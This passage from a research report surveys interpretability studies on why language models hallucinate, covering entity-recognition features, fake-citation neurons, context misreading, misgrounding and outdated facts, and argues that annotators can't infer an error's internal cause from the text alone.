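Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including the probability the model gave the first word or part-word of its answer. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors despite knowledge were above this threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These high-certainty errors recurred across different introductions more often than expected by chance. Correction methods that rely on a model's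 uncertainty did poorly on them, largely because the errors were selected for high certainty.

An annotator who reads "Arctic fox" can tell that the answer is wrong but not which of the four groups it belongs to. Another model could give the same answer because it never learned the right one. Even on questions two models could both answer, only 9 to 16% of the errors that either made after a new introduction were on questions both got wrong. A label based only on the text therefore can't identify this kind of cause.

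*HACK* covers only short questions without supplied documents, and the researchers deliberately provoked the errors that models make despite knowing the answer. The paper therefore can't show how often lawyers or doctors would encounter each group of errors in ordinary use, and it doesn't test misgrounding or context misreading.

### Fabrication and familiar names

Models often invent details when asked about an unfamiliar person or thing, so research on how they recognise names is probably the most relevant to fabrication. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable thing. They found some features that respond to names the model has facts about and others that respond to unfamiliar names. One of the features for unfamiliar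 names was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men", but not for the real names.

They then asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs. When they amplified the feature for unfamiliar names, the model declined to answer nearly every time, and when they removed the feature's influence, it declined far less often. Amplifying the feature for familiar names had only a slight effect overall, although it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

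In a 2025 study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer seem to be active by default, and familiar names suppress them. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar to the model, and it apologised when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers amplified the features for known answers, it instead named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

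The Anthropic study also examined an error that occurred without any change to the model's activations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently recognised the name and guessed the paper.

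These experiments are good evidence that recognising a name helps determine whether a model answers or declines, but weaker evidence about what determines the details it invents. The interventions in the Anthropic study also had to be very strong, and activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

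#### Several signals in one fake reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in different fields of a reference have the same internal signal. They trained separate probes on the title, authors, year, venue and digital identifier (DOI) of references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each probe detected errors in its own field well, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, but was close to guessing on the other fields, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.59.

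This suggests that "fabricated reference" combines several different errors. But a probe trained on names might fail on years because models represent names and numbers differently, even if the errors have the same cause. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened on the neurons themselves. For each field, they identified between 30 and 224 neurons, out of nearly 1.8 million, whose activity predicted errors, and then either switched them off or quadrupled their activity. The table shows the percentage of references in which the field was correct.

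| Field | No change | Its neurons off | Random neurons off | Its neurons at four times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching the neurons off noticeably raised accuracy for only two of the five fields, by about six percentage points each. Each condition covered about 100 references, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. Switching off a few random neurons unexpectedly lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which also suggests that the results are noisy. Amplifying the neurons had a larger effect, but the researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison.

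The interventions also separated the fields much less cleanly than the probes did. Amplifying the title neurons reduced the share of correct author lists to zero. Switching them off raised accuracy for years to 54.5%, while switching off the "year" neurons lowered it slightly. Chen and colleagues accept that the fields share some neurons. The interventions don't support the idea that the five errors have five separate causes, though someone who looked only at the probes would probably conclude that they do.

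*HalluSAE* (2026) also reports single internal features that match particular kinds of error, such as confusing two entities or shifting a number. Neither is one of the four categories, and a shifted number could appear in an outdated fact, a misread document or a misquoted source.

### Context misreading and stored knowledge

When a model contradicts a document it was given, knowledge from its training may have overridden the text. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *ReDeEP*, using answers from RAGTruth. They measured how much a model used the supplied text through its attention heads, and how much stored knowledge it added through its feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher text-use scores in accurate answers than in answers with errors. The later feed-forward layers contributed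 more in the answers with errors.

These are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also intervened. They disrupted the attention heads that copy information from the text, and separately amplified the feed-forward layers associated with errors. Both changes reduced the probability of accurate answers more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that the components matter for accurate answers, but not that their failure causes ordinary misreadings. They also did the reverse, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers whenever their detector gave a high score. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful, which is stronger but still insufficient evidence that these failures cause misreadings.

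Even so, their experiments don't isolate context misreading. They used a single label for any answer with an error, although RAGTruth separates conflicts with the text from baseless additions. Yu and colleagues' later revision of the test answers showed that the labels were also unreliable.

Competition with stored knowledge also can't easily explain every misreading. When Westlaw's tool attributed a company's announcement about Second Life to a court, no obvious fact from training could have overridden the passage. The model may have found the right sentence but lost the information about who was speaking. Sun and colleagues think losing information after finding it is a more common cause of errors than failing to look at it. An annotator can't distinguish these two failures, because both produce an answer that contradicts the document.

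### Misgrounding

No published study appears to isolate a mechanism for misgrounding, though two from 2026 come close. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked for signals inside the model that a citation doesn't support its claim. Two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 documents. Two people who checked 100 of the citation labels reached an average kappa of 0.71, so the error is at least fairly recognisable.

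Dassen and colleagues found stronger activity in the feed-forward layers when citations were correct. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who linked large contributions from those layers to errors, but the two studies measured the contribution differently. Sun and colleagues averaged it over whole answers, while Dassen and colleagues measured it at the number inside each citation. Stored knowledge might help a model choose the right source even if it sometimes distorts the text of an answer.

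Dassen and colleagues also argue that the two models cite sources in different ways. In the smaller model, attention and feed-forward layers pushed in similar directions when a citation was correct. In the larger one, their best classifier indicated the opposite, but two others gave the same result as for the smaller model, so the evidence for a difference is weak. They didn't intervene on either model. Their best detector for the larger model had an AUC of 0.74, and only about a third of the citations it flagged were wrong.

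van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did intervene, but mainly to study when a model adds a citation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference for starting a citation moved:

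Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers an opening bracket to a full stop. A score of 1 means that copying one component's activity into the irrelevant run is enough to restore the full preference for citing.

The activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. These activations apparently encoded whether the same name had appeared in the document. The activations at the answer mattered less than the researchers expected. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names and might cite the document without having used it to produce its answer.

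If so, some misgrounding could occur because a document mentions the right name but doesn't support the claim. This might explain why Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke* as an opinion by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, though the search system could have matched the name before the model saw any text. The experiment offers little direct evidence on citations that fail to support a claim. Weakening the components that van Dort and Heuss identified removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, which is encouraging but a very small sample from one model.

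### Outdated facts

There is less evidence on outdated facts. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) describes attention heads that models rely on to recall facts tied to a particular time, and reports that researchers can manipulate these heads. This could help explain how a model connects a year in a question with the fact that was true then. But people who get an outdated answer often haven't mentioned a year, as when they ask how many member states the European Union has and expect the current number.

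These heads could cause the error only if the model learned both the old number and the new one. To test whether they do, researchers could manipulate the heads while asking the question without a date. If the answer changed from 28 to 27, and manipulating other heads had no such effect, that would be evidence of a specific cause for some outdated facts.

*HACK* doesn't separate outdated facts from other errors. If a model had learned only the old number, 28, and confidently gave it every time, *HACK* would classify the answer as an "uninformed guess" because the model doesn't have the right answer stored. That label is odd for a fact that the model learned correctly and that later changed, and it would also cover a confident invention.

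### One wrong date with four possible causes

Errors that look the same can have different causes, and a single cause can produce errors that look different. Suppose someone asks when a festival begins this year, and the model answers 3 June when the correct date is 10 June. The example is invented, but each cause in the table is plausible.

| Cause | What happened | What might help |
|---|---|---|
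| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the date and guessed | A document that gives the date |
| Stale knowledge | The model learned last year's date | A current document, but not an old one |
| Ignored context | The model had this year's programme but gave a date from memory | A method that makes the model follow the text more closely |
| Failed recall | The model had the right date stored but didn't produce it | A different wording of the question |

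The operational criteria suggested earlier don't separate these causes. If last year's festival began on 3 June, an annotator might reasonably record an outdated fact, even if the model guessed and happened to pick the old date. If the prompt included the correct programme, the annotator would also record context misreading, but couldn't tell from the prompt whether an old fact from training overrode the programme or the model confused two dates on the page. The error could also involve both stale knowledge and ignored context.

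### One kind of guess with several results

A single cause can also produce errors in different categories. The Karpathy answer came from research on why models invent things, but under the criteria suggested earlier it would count as "other error" rather than fabrication, because the paper exists. If the model had guessed a title that didn't exist, an annotator would have labelled the answer a fabrication, even though the same features for familiar names might have caused it.

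A model that recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact could make other errors too. Asked to support a claim with one of Karpathy's papers, it might guess a real paper that doesn't support the claim (misgrounding). Asked where Karpathy works, it might guess a former employer (an outdated fact). Reducing the tendency to guess could therefore reduce errors in several categories at once, and such a drop would not be evidence of several separate fixes.

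### What an annotator can't see

An annotator who sees only the text can't tell whether the model had the right answer stored. A confident tone also doesn't show how much probability the model assigned to its answer, because two models can write the same sentence with very different probabilities. Even a correct answer with a valid citation may have come from the model's memory, with the citation added because a name matched.

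Seeing the text the model was given, or asking it the question again, would help annotators work out the causes of some errors. But to find out whether a particular component of the model caused an error, researchers have to change the model's activations, which outsiders generally can't do with commercial tools.

Some of the labels suggest a process inside the model, which annotators can't observe. "Context misreading" sounds like a failure to read, and "fabrication" sounds like invention. As used here, they describe only how a statement relates to a text or to the world. A guideline should probably state this, so that annotators don't disagree over guesses about what happened inside the model.

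### Why categories based on appearance can still be useful

People can use these labels to decide how to correct an error, even if the labels don't identify its cause. A lawyer should remove a cited case if it is fabricated, but if the citation is misgrounded, the lawyer might look for another case that supports the same claim. If a statement is outdated, the lawyer needs the current law. None of these decisions depends on which neurons or attention heads were active when the model wrote the answer.

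Some repairs don't depend on what caused the error. A program that looks up every cited case in court records can catch nonexistent ones whether the model guessed, copied a mistake from a document or combined two real names. Another can compare each quotation with its source. These programs examine the finished text, so categories that describe the text suit them well.

Categories based on appearance are much less helpful for choosing a repair inside the model. For example, steering might help if the model has stored the right answer, but none of the four labels shows whether it has. A label can still help a developer decide what to test first. If an error is labeled an outdated fact, it makes sense to check the dates of the supplied documents before changing the model.
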